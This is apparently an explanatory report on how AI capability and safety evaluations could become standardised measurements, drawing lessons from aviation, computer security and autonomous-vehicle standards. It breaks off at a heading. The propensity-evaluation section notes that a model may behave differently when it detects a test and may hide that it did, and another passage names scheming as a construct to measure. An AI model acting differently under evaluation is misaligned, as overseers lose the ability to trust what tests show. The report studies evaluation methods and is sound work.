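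These results apply to extremely low failure rates in systems that run continuously. An emergency shutdown system that operates only when something else goes wrong might need to fail less than once in 1,000 demands, and 3,000 realistic tests without a failure would support that. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers should measure reliability where they can. He expects standards to leave out this measurement because it isn't possible in every case, so a company that only follows the standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

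### Grading the work instead of the result

Aviation regulators kept the one-in-a-billion target for aircraft systems, but they accepted evidence about how developers had written and checked the software instead of requiring them to demonstrate the target by testing. The main document, DO-178, first appeared in 1982. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) describes its third version, DO-178B. Developers must meet 66 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and 65, 57 or 28 for less critical software. The objectives include reviewing the design, tracing each requirement to the code that implements it, and having people outside the development team carry out some of the checks.

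Rushby points out that the targets for aircraft systems are failure rates, while the objectives for software concern whether the code is correct. It is not obvious why meeting 66 objectives instead of 57 should make failures ten thousand times rarer. *Scientific Certification*, a set of slides by Rushby, sums up the approach as "we'll show how hard we've tried". The next version of the standard, DO-178C, warns against assigning failure rates to software based on its level.

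The drafters also did not write down the argument connecting each objective to safety. At the highest level, for example, developers must test each condition in a decision to show that it can change the outcome by itself. This requirement makes the testing thorough, forces developers to write detailed requirements, and exposes code that no requirement calls for. A company that proposed a substitute might achieve only the thorough testing. NASA researchers later reconstructed the missing argument in a report for the FAA.

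The approach seems to have worked well. When Rushby wrote, investigators had not blamed software for any crash in passenger service. He gave some of the credit to factors other than the standard. Aircraft are alike and change slowly, with 10 to 20 years between generations. A few experienced companies build most of them, and investigators study every accident. So it is hard to tell how much the standard's 66 objectives contributed to the safety record.

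Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. The code did what its requirements specified, but the requirements were dangerous. Boeing had classed a malfunction of this system as less than catastrophic, so the ban on single faults with catastrophic effects did not apply. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reports that Boeing argued to regulators that the system's record on a military tanker was sufficient evidence, although the airliner's version differed in important ways. A standard for checking code against requirements gives little protection when the company has misjudged the danger those requirements should address.

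### Computer security

In 1983 the US Department of Defense published criteria for evaluating secure computers, known as the Orange Book. The classes ranged from D, for systems that failed to qualify for a higher class, to A1. A system in class C2 had to identify each user and keep a log of what they did. To reach A1, developers also had to specify the design mathematically and show that it enforced the security policy. The classes therefore combined security features with assurance, the grounds for believing that the features work.

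The Orange Book did not set a maximum rate of break-ins, and it is hard to see how it could have. The 3/n formula assumes that the test resembles normal use, but attackers search for unusual inputs. A flaw that ordinary users would not run into in a thousand years may become a daily problem once an attacker finds it.

Evaluations were slow, and each applied only to a particular setup. In 1995 Microsoft's Windows NT 3.5 received a C2 rating, but only for a computer with no network connection, while businesses were connecting their computers to the internet.

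The United States, Canada and several European countries then combined their schemes into the Common Criteria, which became an international standard in 1999. It separated security features from assurance. A vendor writes a document listing the threats its product should resist and the features that resist them. A laboratory then evaluates the product at one of seven assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. Higher levels require more design documents, more testing and a more thorough search for weaknesses. The level describes how closely the laboratory examined the product, so a product with modest security claims can have a higher level than one with ambitious claims.

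Windows 2000 received a certificate at EAL4 in 2002. Its evaluation used a threat profile for well-managed organisations whose users were not hostile, which covered only casual or accidental attempts to get past the security. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, argued that the rating showed Microsoft had done a lot of paperwork but revealed almost nothing about the software's quality. Other critics pointed out that vendors chose and paid the laboratories, and that a security update could leave customers running a version that nobody had evaluated.

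Despite the criticism, the evaluations may still have been useful, since writing down a design and having outsiders read it can expose mistakes. But a buyer who wanted protection from determined attackers could easily misread the certificate. Kroll and colleagues list "symbolic compliance" and easily gamed standards among the recurring hazards in organisations that later had disasters.

The United States later moved away from general assurance levels and began to require products such as firewalls to pass tests written for their type of product. These tests are easier to repeat and compare. Deciding which attackers to plan for still takes judgment, but a committee now decides for a whole class of products instead of leaving it to each vendor.

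### Self-driving cars

One way to test a self-driving car is to count the miles it drives without a fatal accident. American drivers have roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles, so by the 3/n formula the car would have to drive about 300 million miles without one to show that it was at least as safe. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation used the death rate at the time to calculate a requirement of 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take about 12 and a half years to drive that far. A company with thousands of cars could do it much faster, but it would have to put them on public roads before it had shown they were safe, and it would probably update the software during the test, so the miles would not all test the same version.

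UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles and other autonomous products, instead requires the developer to write a safety case and specifies what that argument must cover. The American standards organisation UL published it in 2020, and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting.

Much of the document consists of prompts about things developers might have overlooked, such as unusual road users, failing sensors, poor maintenance and people who misuse the vehicle. If a prompt does not apply to a product, the developer usually has to explain why. The developer must also have the safety case independently assessed and collect data after release to check its assumptions.

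UL 4600 requires developers to choose a safety target and defend it. It does not specify how many crashes are acceptable, how many miles to drive or which sensors to use. The drafters had little basis for setting a common target, since companies were using different designs in different places, from motorways to university campuses. But they could list the mistakes that engineers already knew about.

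This combines two approaches that Rushby contrasts. Ordinary standards collect the experience of a whole industry, but they change slowly and may not suit a new design. A safety case can be tailored to one design, but the single company writing it may miss something that a committee would have caught. The prompts give that company some of the committee's experience. An assessor can check that the safety case addresses each prompt, but two competent assessors may still disagree about whether the answers are good enough.

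### What made numerical standards possible

The boiler code and the targets for aircraft hardware had several advantages. The technology changed slowly enough that experience with one product applied to the next. Failures were frequent and easy to see. People agreed on what counted as harm, and engineers had a theory connecting the design to the failure. The table gives a rough comparison.

| | Stable technology | Frequent, visible failures | Agreed harm | Accepted theory | What the standard fixed |
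|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boilers | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | A maximum pressure |
| Aircraft hardware | Yes | Yes, for individual parts | Yes | Yes | A maximum failure rate |
| Aircraft software | Mostly | No | Yes | No | Development objectives |
| Secure computers | No | Yes, but attackers adapt | Partly | No | Features and depth of evaluation |
| Self-driving cars | No | Yes, for minor crashes | Mostly | No | Contents of a safety case |

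Catastrophic failures of aircraft hardware were rare, but engineers could make up for the scarce data because they could observe the failures of individual parts and had a theory for combining them.

Frontier AI models are not very stable, because developers release new ones several times a year and change existing ones in between. A new model may behave differently even when its developer used similar methods, so a good record for the old model is weaker evidence about the new one than it would be for an aircraft.

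Some failures, such as making false statements and giving in to manipulative requests, happen often enough for testers to count. Models also handle so many conversations that 3/n can be a demanding test. If a developer checked three million randomly chosen conversations and found no private medical records in any of them, the 95% upper limit for ordinary use would be one in a million. That limit would hold only if each conversation was checked correctly, and it would not cover people deliberately trying to extract the records. The outcomes that capability thresholds address, such as an attack with a biological weapon, are far too rare to count, and waiting for enough of them to estimate a rate would be unacceptable.

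Agreement about harm also varies. Almost everyone would count deaths from such a weapon as harm, but people agree less about political persuasion, or about when an unhelpful answer to a medical question becomes harmful. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop organised by the computer scientist Rajeev Alur, found no single concise definition of safety among researchers. Participants agreed that how serious an unsafe action is depends on its context.

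The biggest obstacle may be the lack of a theory. Researchers can predict fairly well how a model's average error in predicting text will fall as they train it with more computing power. But while engineers can use the boiler formula to calculate pressure from thickness, researchers have no formula that uses the details of training to calculate the probability that a model will help someone make a weapon.

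This also makes it hard to add a margin of safety. A boiler that can hold 700 pounds per square inch can be expected to hold 150, because more pressure always means more strain. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually has no comparable scale of stress and fails on particular combinations of events. The same seems true of AI models, which can solve a hard problem and then make a mistake on a simple one. Passing a difficult safety test therefore does not guarantee that a model will behave well in easier situations.

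Engineers and regulators can set a standard before they have a complete theory. The boiler committee chose its factor of safety before engineers understood well how cracks spread through metal, and later committees revised it as they learned more. Aviation regulators also started from a guess about the number of catastrophic failure conditions. The FAA still uses the resulting figures because aircraft designed with them, together with its other guidance, have had an acceptable safety record.

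AI regulators could begin with a convention in the same way, but they would need a way to find out if it was wrong. Boilers would have kept exploding if the boiler code had been too lax, whereas a limit on help with biological weapons could be too lax without anyone noticing until an attack. Even then, investigators might not learn that the attackers had used a model.

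## How far can AI evaluations become reliable measurements?

The boiler code limited pressure, and inspectors could enforce the limit because good gauges gave nearly the same reading at the same pressure. Regulators who want to limit what AI models can do have no such gauge and rely largely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A model that correctly answers 160 of the 200 biology questions in a benchmark scores 80%. There may be much less evidence behind that score than behind a pressure reading, even though it looks as definite.

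### What makes a number a measurement

Metrology, the science of measurement, starts by defining the measurand, the quantity to be measured. "The length of this steel rod" is an incomplete definition, because a one-metre rod grows by about a hundredth of a millimetre for each degree it warms. Engineers therefore specify its length at 20 °C.

A technician calibrates an instrument by comparing it with a reference of known value and recording the difference. A workshop might check its gauges against those of a calibration laboratory, which checks its own against those of a national institute. The institute ties its gauges to the definition of the metre. If every comparison in this chain has a stated uncertainty, the workshop's measurements are traceable to the metre.

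A measurement is repeatable if the same person gets nearly the same result with the same instrument a short time later. It is reproducible if other people get nearly the same result in other laboratories with other instruments. Repeatable results can still be wrong. For example, a ruler with a worn end gives the same wrong length every time. A careful laboratory therefore states an uncertainty, the range of values that the quantity being measured could reasonably have. This range should allow for possible faults in the instrument as well as the scatter between readings.

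Evaluators can check repeatability by running a benchmark again, and reproducibility by asking another laboratory to run it. Calibration is harder because nobody has a reference model with a known amount of reasoning ability. Evaluators often compare models with human experts instead, but experts differ from one another. Even the quantity being measured is often unclear. Keller, Steed and Bergman, who work on AI testing at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), write in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* that many evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured".

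### Standardizing temperature without a reference

Early thermometer makers had no reference either. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how they managed. They first needed fixed points, meaning events that always happen at the same temperature. Early proposals included the melting of butter and the heat of human blood. Boiling water was more promising, but its temperature also varied. The Genevan scientist Jean-André De Luc removed the dissolved air from some water and got it to 112 °C before it boiled. In 1777 a Royal Society committee led by Henry Cavendish recommended holding the thermometer in the steam, where the temperature was steadier.

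The makers could now mark 0 and 100 on a thermometer and divide the space between into equal parts. But when a mercury thermometer made this way reads 50, an alcohol one reads about 44 and a water one about 26. At most one of these liquids can expand evenly with temperature. To find out which, an experimenter would already need a thermometer that gives the true temperature.

In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault chose between types of thermometer by making several of each type and checking whether they agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed closely, even when he filled them with air at different densities, so he chose air. He had to assume only that a bath of liquid has one temperature at a time. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature through the theory of heat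 engines, and experiments showed that air thermometers came close to his scale.

Scientists can therefore standardize a quantity before they have an independent check on their instruments. But Regnault's method could only eliminate bad thermometers. Thermometers that agreed might still have shared a fault, and scientists needed a theory of heat to rule that out. Similarly, ten AI benchmarks might rank models in the same order because they all reward skill at multiple-choice questions.

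### What psychological testing adds

Psychologists have long measured things they cannot observe directly, such as anxiety. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl explained how to justify such a test in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept it is said to measure. They wrote that it matters whenever psychologists interpret a test as measuring a quality "which is not 'operationally defined'" (quoted in Branford and Kraft, *The Benchmark Trap*, 2026), meaning that no agreed procedure defines it.

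Cronbach and Meehl proposed testing the predictions that follow from a theory of the concept being measured. For example, scores on an anxiety test should rise before surgery and correlate with a fast pulse, but only weakly with vocabulary. If a prediction fails, either the test or the theory is wrong, and it may take more studies to tell which. The evidence for a test therefore builds up gradually, and no single comparison with a reference can replace it.

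An AI benchmark needs the same kind of evidence. If a set of biology questions is supposed to show how much a model could help in a laboratory, people should get more done there with high-scoring models than with low-scoring ones. The scores should not depend on whether the answers are labeled with letters or numbers. Evaluators often skip this work. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, more than half of which had a contested definition of what they measured or no definition. Nearly half came with no argument or evidence that they measured what they were supposed to.

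The resulting errors can be large. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an airline booking test in which an AI agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks. Such an agent can pass whenever the right response is to leave a booking alone, and it would have received the same score every time the test was run.

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) proposes drawing on both metrology and psychological measurement. Metrology suits hardware quantities, such as the amount of computation. Scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own, is closer to what psychologists study because observers have to infer it from behaviour. Engineers can count the calculations used to train a model far more precisely than they can measure what it learned, but the count is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

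Perrier's proposal is only an outline of a system of units, but it explains what a single scale of capability would require. Before anyone assigns numbers, the relation "at least as capable as" has to put models in a consistent order. If one model is better at biology and another at programming, there is no such order until someone decides how much each skill counts. Evaluators can't safely assume that a model has one level of ability regardless of the task or how people use it, the way Regnault could assume that a bath had one temperature.

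### The guidance that evaluators now have

In January 2026 NIST published a draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2). It covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The practices are voluntary, and NIST invited comments until 31 March in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST's news list showed no final version in early December, so NIST AI 800-2 still appears to be a draft.

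Some comments asked for better measurement. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urged NIST to treat reliability as a separate goal from accuracy. The researchers had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that the same agent, given the same task under the same conditions, often produced different results. They recommended repeating each task and rewording the instructions. Other comments addressed what evaluators should care about. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, joined 17 other groups in asking NIST to make civil rights principles an explicit requirement. Evaluators could meet the Princeton researchers' request by running more tests, but the civil rights proposal would require someone to decide which harms evaluators must look for.

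In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators. The network's members are the governments and AI institutes of Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Best Practice* recommends that evaluators define what they are measuring before they start, keep full logs, record the exact version of the model, and check automatic graders against human ones. It covers much of what a test-method standard would, but leaves most of the settings to the evaluator. Two laboratories could therefore follow it faithfully and get different scores, although their records should help explain the difference.

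The guide covers only automated tests that somebody else has already written. It leaves out the following:

| Out of scope | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Building evaluations | Writing new tasks and scoring rules |
| Interpreting results | Working out what a score means |
| Red-teaming | Attacking a system to find its vulnerabilities |
| Agentic evaluations | Testing systems that use tools and carry out long tasks |
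| Expert assessment | Having specialists judge whether a system can do professional work |
| Propensity evaluations | Testing how likely a model is to behave in a certain way |
| Human uplift studies | Comparing how well people do a task with AI and without it |
| Open-world evaluations | Testing systems on open-ended tasks in realistic settings |

Many determinations that matter for safety depend on work in this table. Some of the omissions probably just reflect the order in which the institutes are working. The network chose automated tests because new evaluators are likely to run them first, and it notes that many of its practices also apply to agents. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network's members will pay particular attention to agents next.

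On 24 November, NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) requested comments on draft guidance for evaluating human uplift, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" stands for super intelligence.) In a typical uplift study, researchers randomly assign some people to work with a model and others to work without it, as in a drug trial. The statistics are well established. But researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a real weapon, so even with excellent guidance they will still have to use safer tasks and infer the rest, as Weinberg's radiation scientists had to infer the effect on people from mice.

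Propensity evaluations have a different problem because the test may change the behaviour being measured. The network warns that a model may act differently when something in its instructions suggests a test, and that it may detect a test without mentioning it. A cold thermometer also slightly cools the tea it is measuring, but a physicist can calculate the correction. AI evaluators have no such formula, though better tools for examining a model's internal workings might eventually provide one.

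A standard could specify how many specialists assess a system and which scoring guide they use, but the specialists would still rely on their expert judgment. In red-teaming, a fixed list of attacks is easier to standardize than the search for new ones.

Some limits on interpreting evaluation scores are temporary, but others will remain after more research. Researchers could find out whether a score of 80% on biology questions predicts success in a laboratory. If it does, someone still has to decide whether a model that gives that much help is too dangerous to release, and people could disagree about this even with complete evidence. Building evaluations will also continue to require judgment, because somebody has to choose which harms to test for.

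### What an error bar covers

Take the model that answered 160 of 200 questions correctly. Its score is only an estimate of how well it would do on a much larger supply of similar questions. If p is the score and n is the number of questions, the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is:

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/200) ≈ 0.028

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors, or 5.5 percentage points, in each direction. The result is 80%, with an interval from 74.5% to 85.5%. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, an interval half as wide would take four times as many questions.

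People might use the score to estimate either of two quantities, and this interval applies to only one of them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on these 200 questions, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the questions that could have been in the benchmark.

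Suppose Model A always answers the same 160 of 200 questions correctly, while Model B has an 80% chance of getting each question right. Model A will score exactly 80% every time, so its benchmark accuracy is certain. Its generalized accuracy is still uncertain by 5.5 points either way. Repeat runs won't narrow that range, but new questions could. Model B's score will vary from run to run, and averaging ten runs would narrow its interval to about 1.8 points either way. A developer could try to fix Model A by looking for what its 40 failures have in common, but Model B might fail on any question.

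NIST AI 800-3 separates these sources of variation with generalized linear mixed models, a kind of statistical model that is common in other fields. In a simple version, the chance p that an AI model answers a question correctly depends on the model's ability a and the question's difficulty d:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − d

The chance of a correct answer is 50% when ability equals difficulty and about 73% when ability exceeds difficulty by 1. The statistician estimates the abilities and difficulties together from all the answers, assuming the difficulties follow a particular distribution, such as a bell curve.

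Keller and colleagues tried this on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, the method's estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to simple averages but had narrower intervals. The method requires extra assumptions, which evaluators can partly check. The usual formula, like the one above, gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but an unnecessarily wide one for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models differed clearly on the benchmark itself, but the difference was no longer clear after the researchers accounted for the choice of questions. A buyer who chose the higher-scoring model might therefore find no advantage on other questions.

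The analysis also showed that the difficulty ratings question writers assigned on GPQA-Diamond were only weakly related to how hard each question was for the models. The writers may have rated the questions poorly, or different things may be hard for people and models. If the second explanation is right, a model's success on questions that are hard for experts is weaker evidence that it has an expert's other abilities.

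### What the error bar leaves out

The 5.5 points account for the choice of questions and the randomness of the model's answers, but not for the wording of the prompt, the effort spent on getting good answers, the model's earlier exposure to the questions, or mistakes in grading.

The Princeton researchers found that agents could fail when someone reworded a request without changing its meaning. Suppose several reasonable wordings give scores with a standard deviation of 3 points, and an evaluator picks one at random. If the two sources of error are independent, their variances add:

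√(2.8² + 3²) ≈ 4.1

The interval is now about 8 points either way instead of 5.5. With 20,000 questions, the sampling error would almost disappear, but the interval would still be nearly 6 points either way. To narrow the interval further, the evaluator would have to average over several wordings. The 3 points are an illustration, but effects of this size occur in practice. Caban cites a study of customer-service agents in which success rates differed by up to 9 points depending on which AI model played the customer.

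Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform at its best, or at whatever level the evaluation is meant to measure. Evaluators may rewrite the instructions, give the model more time to reason, provide tools, or turn off safeguards that make it refuse. If a week of this work raises the score from 80% to 90%, the new score lies outside the original interval. The interval was calculated correctly, but it described the model's performance with the original setup, and the mistake was to read it as a limit on what the model could do.

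When evaluators want to know the most a model can do, this error usually makes the score too low, because they have put in too little effort. They can never be sure that another week of work wouldn't raise the score. A comparison that uses the same prompt for every model may still be unfair, because the prompt may suit some models better than others. The network therefore recommends always scoring answers in the same way, but choosing whether to use the same prompts based on the purpose of the test.

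Too much tuning can also mislead, because the instructions may end up working only on the questions used to tune them. As a rule of thumb, the network suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and reserving 20% to 30% for the final result. With 200 questions, that might leave 50 for the final test, and the sampling error at a score of 80% would double to about 11 points either way. With a small benchmark, evaluators therefore have to choose between thorough elicitation and a precise result.

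The number of attempts also changes what an evaluation measures. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each try, it has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent tries. Both figures are accurate, but a customer who needs the right answer first time should care about the 30%, while an attacker who can try repeatedly and recognise success should care about the 97%.

Contamination happens when a model has seen the test questions during training. If the model in the example had seen 40 of the 200 questions and remembered every answer, it would have got 120 of the other 160 right. Its score on new questions would be 75% instead of 80%. Adding more questions from the same contaminated source would narrow the interval without correcting this error.

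The obvious remedy is to keep questions secret. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that grades models on data unavailable elsewhere, as Kelley reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* adds that the programme will start with models that handle both images and text. But outsiders can't check whether secret questions are any good, and they have to trust whoever holds them. Branford and Kraft describe how OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that it then used to advertise its o3 model. OpenAI and the company that made the benchmark kept the arrangement secret until o3's release, and OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems.

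Grading errors can push a score either way. Suppose an automatic grader accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If it reports a score of 80%, the true score is:

(0.80 − 0.10)/(0.95 − 0.10) ≈ 82%

If the grader accepts 30% of wrong answers instead, the true score is about 77%. Evaluators can make this correction only if they have compared the grader with careful human graders, and even that gives only estimates of its error rates. Simple agreement is a poor guide because two graders who each accept 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time. Caban examined 55 papers on testing AI agents and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement that corrects for chance. He chose the papers deliberately rather than at random, so the proportion may differ in the field as a whole.

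Caban also argues that such failures compound. If choosing the tasks preserves 70% of what a test should measure, simulating users preserves 80% of that, and grading preserves 75% of what is left, the test retains 42%. He presents this as a rough model rather than a theorem. It is probably best taken as a warning, since validity is hard to express as a percentage and errors sometimes cancel out. For instance, contamination might raise a score by about as much as poor elicitation lowers it, so the result would look accurate by accident.

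Evaluators who try several prompts can include the effect of wording in the interval. They can also correct for a grader's errors if they have measured its error rates. Poor elicitation and contamination are harder to include, because the size of their effects is usually unknown and each pushes the score in one direction. A wider interval centred on 80% would misrepresent them. Evaluators would be more accurate if they reported the interval along with how much elicitation they did and what they know about contamination.

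### Would better measurement settle the disputes?

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists better metrology as a priority, to make risk measurements precise and repeatable. This should narrow many disputes. For example, two laboratories that report scores of 70% and 85% for the same model might discover that one gave it more time to reason. Common rules would also make it harder to choose flattering test conditions. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" by using different models for different benchmarks. If evaluators had to record the exact model used for each test, they could not do this without breaking a clear rule.

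However, better statistics cannot remove the choices that went into the benchmark. Generalized accuracy covers only questions similar to those already in the benchmark. Branford and Kraft cite a study of 20 question-answering benchmarks, several of which contained too many questions about men and Western places. Adding more questions of the same kind would narrow the interval without making the benchmark more representative. A statistician could reweight the questions, but someone would first have to decide what mix the benchmark should have.

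Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that safety benchmarks involve value judgments in a way that ordinary benchmarks do not. GPT-5 writes better and knows more than the much older GPT-2, but this may also make it count as less safe, because GPT-2 could not have helped anyone design a weapon. Of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed, 170 tested only for dangers that researchers had already defined. Only 36 distinguished between more and less serious harm, and just 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale.

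Researchers can fix part of this by multiplying the rate at which a model fails to refuse harmful requests by how common those requests are in real use, as Yu and colleagues suggest. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of requests related to self-harm and 95.1% of requests for hateful content. Self-harm requests made up about 5 in 10,000 real conversations, and requests for hateful content made up about 14 in 10,000. The formula gives about one unrefused self-harm request and seven unrefused requests for hateful content in every 100,000 conversations.

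These figures are more useful than the refusal rates alone, provided the test requests resemble real ones. Better data could make them more accurate. But a developer with time to fix only one of the two problems would still have to decide whether one harmful answer about self-harm is worse than seven hateful ones.

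## Can a dangerous-capability threshold be written as a pass-or-fail test?

Nobody can safely test whether a model would help someone carry out a real attack, so companies and legislators base capability thresholds on proxies that are easier to measure than the danger itself. The easiest to specify is the amount of computing used to train the model. Benchmark scores are harder to specify, and trials of how much a model helps people are harder still. Verbal descriptions such as "significant" help are the hardest to turn into a test, but they come closest to what people worry about.

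### Training compute

Two laws set thresholds for the number of operations (individual calculations) used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, authorities presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then assess and reduce the model's large-scale risks. California's Senate Bill 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

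Engineers can estimate the figure from the size of the model and its training data. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or part of a word):

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is over the European threshold and about a third of the Californian one. Two engineers should get nearly the same answer if they agree on what counts as training. California's law, for example, counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. A developer can also do this calculation before training starts, when no other test of the model is possible.

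Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and it gets worse as algorithms improve. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which developers use three times as much compute and their algorithms become three times as efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train this year would take 10²⁵ next year and about 3 × 10²⁴ the year after. An equally dangerous model could therefore fall below a fixed threshold. A developer could also exceed the threshold by wasting compute on a poor model.

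The EU's legislators allowed for both errors. A developer can argue that its model poses no such risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the European Commission can designate a model below it or change the threshold itself. The threshold works best as a filter that selects models for a closer look. Neither law's threshold came from an experiment, and the two differ by a factor of ten.

### Benchmark scores

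A benchmark threshold might require extra safeguards for any model that correctly answers at least 80% of a set of questions about laboratory work. This measures danger more directly than compute does, because it tests what the model can do. A standard could specify the questions, the number of attempts and the score that triggers the safeguards.

A pass-or-fail test is usually better at ruling out a dangerous capability than at confirming one. A model that fails simple laboratory questions even after thorough elicitation probably can't guide a novice through a difficult experiment, but a model that passes may not be able to either. Once models get nearly everything right, the test also stops distinguishing a model just over the threshold from one far beyond it.

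Anthropic's best task-based tests of how well models do AI research had saturated, or become too easy to show further improvement, according to a blog post on the company's second risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", though the post describes the company as less convinced than before. Harder tests are difficult to write. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR staff member doubts that colleagues there can create software tasks long and hard enough to measure what current AI agents can do.

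### Measured help to people

An uplift trial might use a harmless task, such as repairing a broken radio within a day. Researchers randomly assign 100 novices to work with or without the model, 50 in each group. If 10 succeed without it and 20 succeed with it, the success rates are 20% and 40%, a gain of 20 percentage points.

The standard error of the gain is:

√(0.2 × 0.8/50 + 0.4 × 0.6/50) ≈ 0.089

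The 95% interval therefore runs from about 2.5 to 37.5 points.

Suppose a standard sets the threshold at a gain of 15 points. The model very probably helps, because the whole interval is above zero, but the trial has neither shown that the gain exceeds 15 points nor ruled it out. Whether the developer must add safeguards therefore depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the standard requires safeguards only when a trial shows a gain above 15 points, the developer doesn't have to add them. If it requires safeguards unless a trial shows a gain below 15 points, the developer has to add them.

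The burden of proof also affects how large a trial a developer will want to run. With only 10 people in each group, the same success rates would give an interval from about −19 to 59 points. Such an uninformative trial would benefit a developer that has to act only on proof of danger, while a developer that has to prove safety would have a reason to pay for a larger one. If the measured gain stayed at 20 points, each group would need about 615 people for the interval to exclude 15 points.

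A regulator could instead ask how likely it is that the gain exceeds 15 points. After the trial, someone with no prior opinion would put this probability at about 71%. That would be enough for an official who considers a missed danger twenty times as bad as a needless restriction, whose cut-off C/(C + L) is 4.8%, but not for one who insists on 95% certainty before acting.

A standard could set the test's time limit, scoring and number of participants in advance. It would also have to specify whether to express the gain from using the model as a difference or a ratio. If a model raises participants' success rate from 1% to 5%, the gain is only four percentage points, but five times as many people succeed. When the test concerns a weapon, the ratio may matter more.

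The result also depends on which tools the comparison group may use. If its members can use last year's model, the trial measures only what the new model adds to it. Four successive models could each add 10 points, and none would reach a 15-point threshold, even though together they added 40. Comparing every model with the tools available in one fixed year avoids this problem, but the comparison becomes less realistic as those tools become obsolete.

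It may also be hard to find people willing to work without AI. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the organisation's randomised trials with software developers as no longer reliable, because some developers decline to take part or withhold tasks. If they withhold the tasks where AI helps most, the trials will understate the gain.

### Verbal thresholds

Most company thresholds are verbal descriptions. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. The table compares it with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

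| | Help with weapons | Acceleration of AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons | "Double the rate of progress", plausibly in large part because of AI |
| OpenAI | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021 | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
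| Google DeepMind | Help that leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |

These descriptions can cover kinds of help that trial designers have not anticipated. For example, a model might help an attacker most by explaining why an experiment keeps failing, which a set of exam questions may not test. But the descriptions use words such as "significantly" and "meaningful", which are open to interpretation.

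Adding detail to a threshold can make it clearer without turning it into a pass-or-fail test. Anthropic has a separate threshold for new kinds of weapon, which a model meets if it can replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic explains in footnotes that "a small number" might mean hundreds, that the team using the model might have millions of dollars, and that the weapon could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. These details make Anthropic's concern much clearer, but they don't specify which test result would show that a model can replace such a specialist. Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed its thresholds.

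The thresholds for AI research look more precise because two of them contain numbers, but OpenAI and Anthropic still have to decide what counts as progress. OpenAI's threshold requires progress to become five times as fast and Anthropic's requires it to double, so the same speedup could meet one and not the other.

### What doubling the rate of progress means

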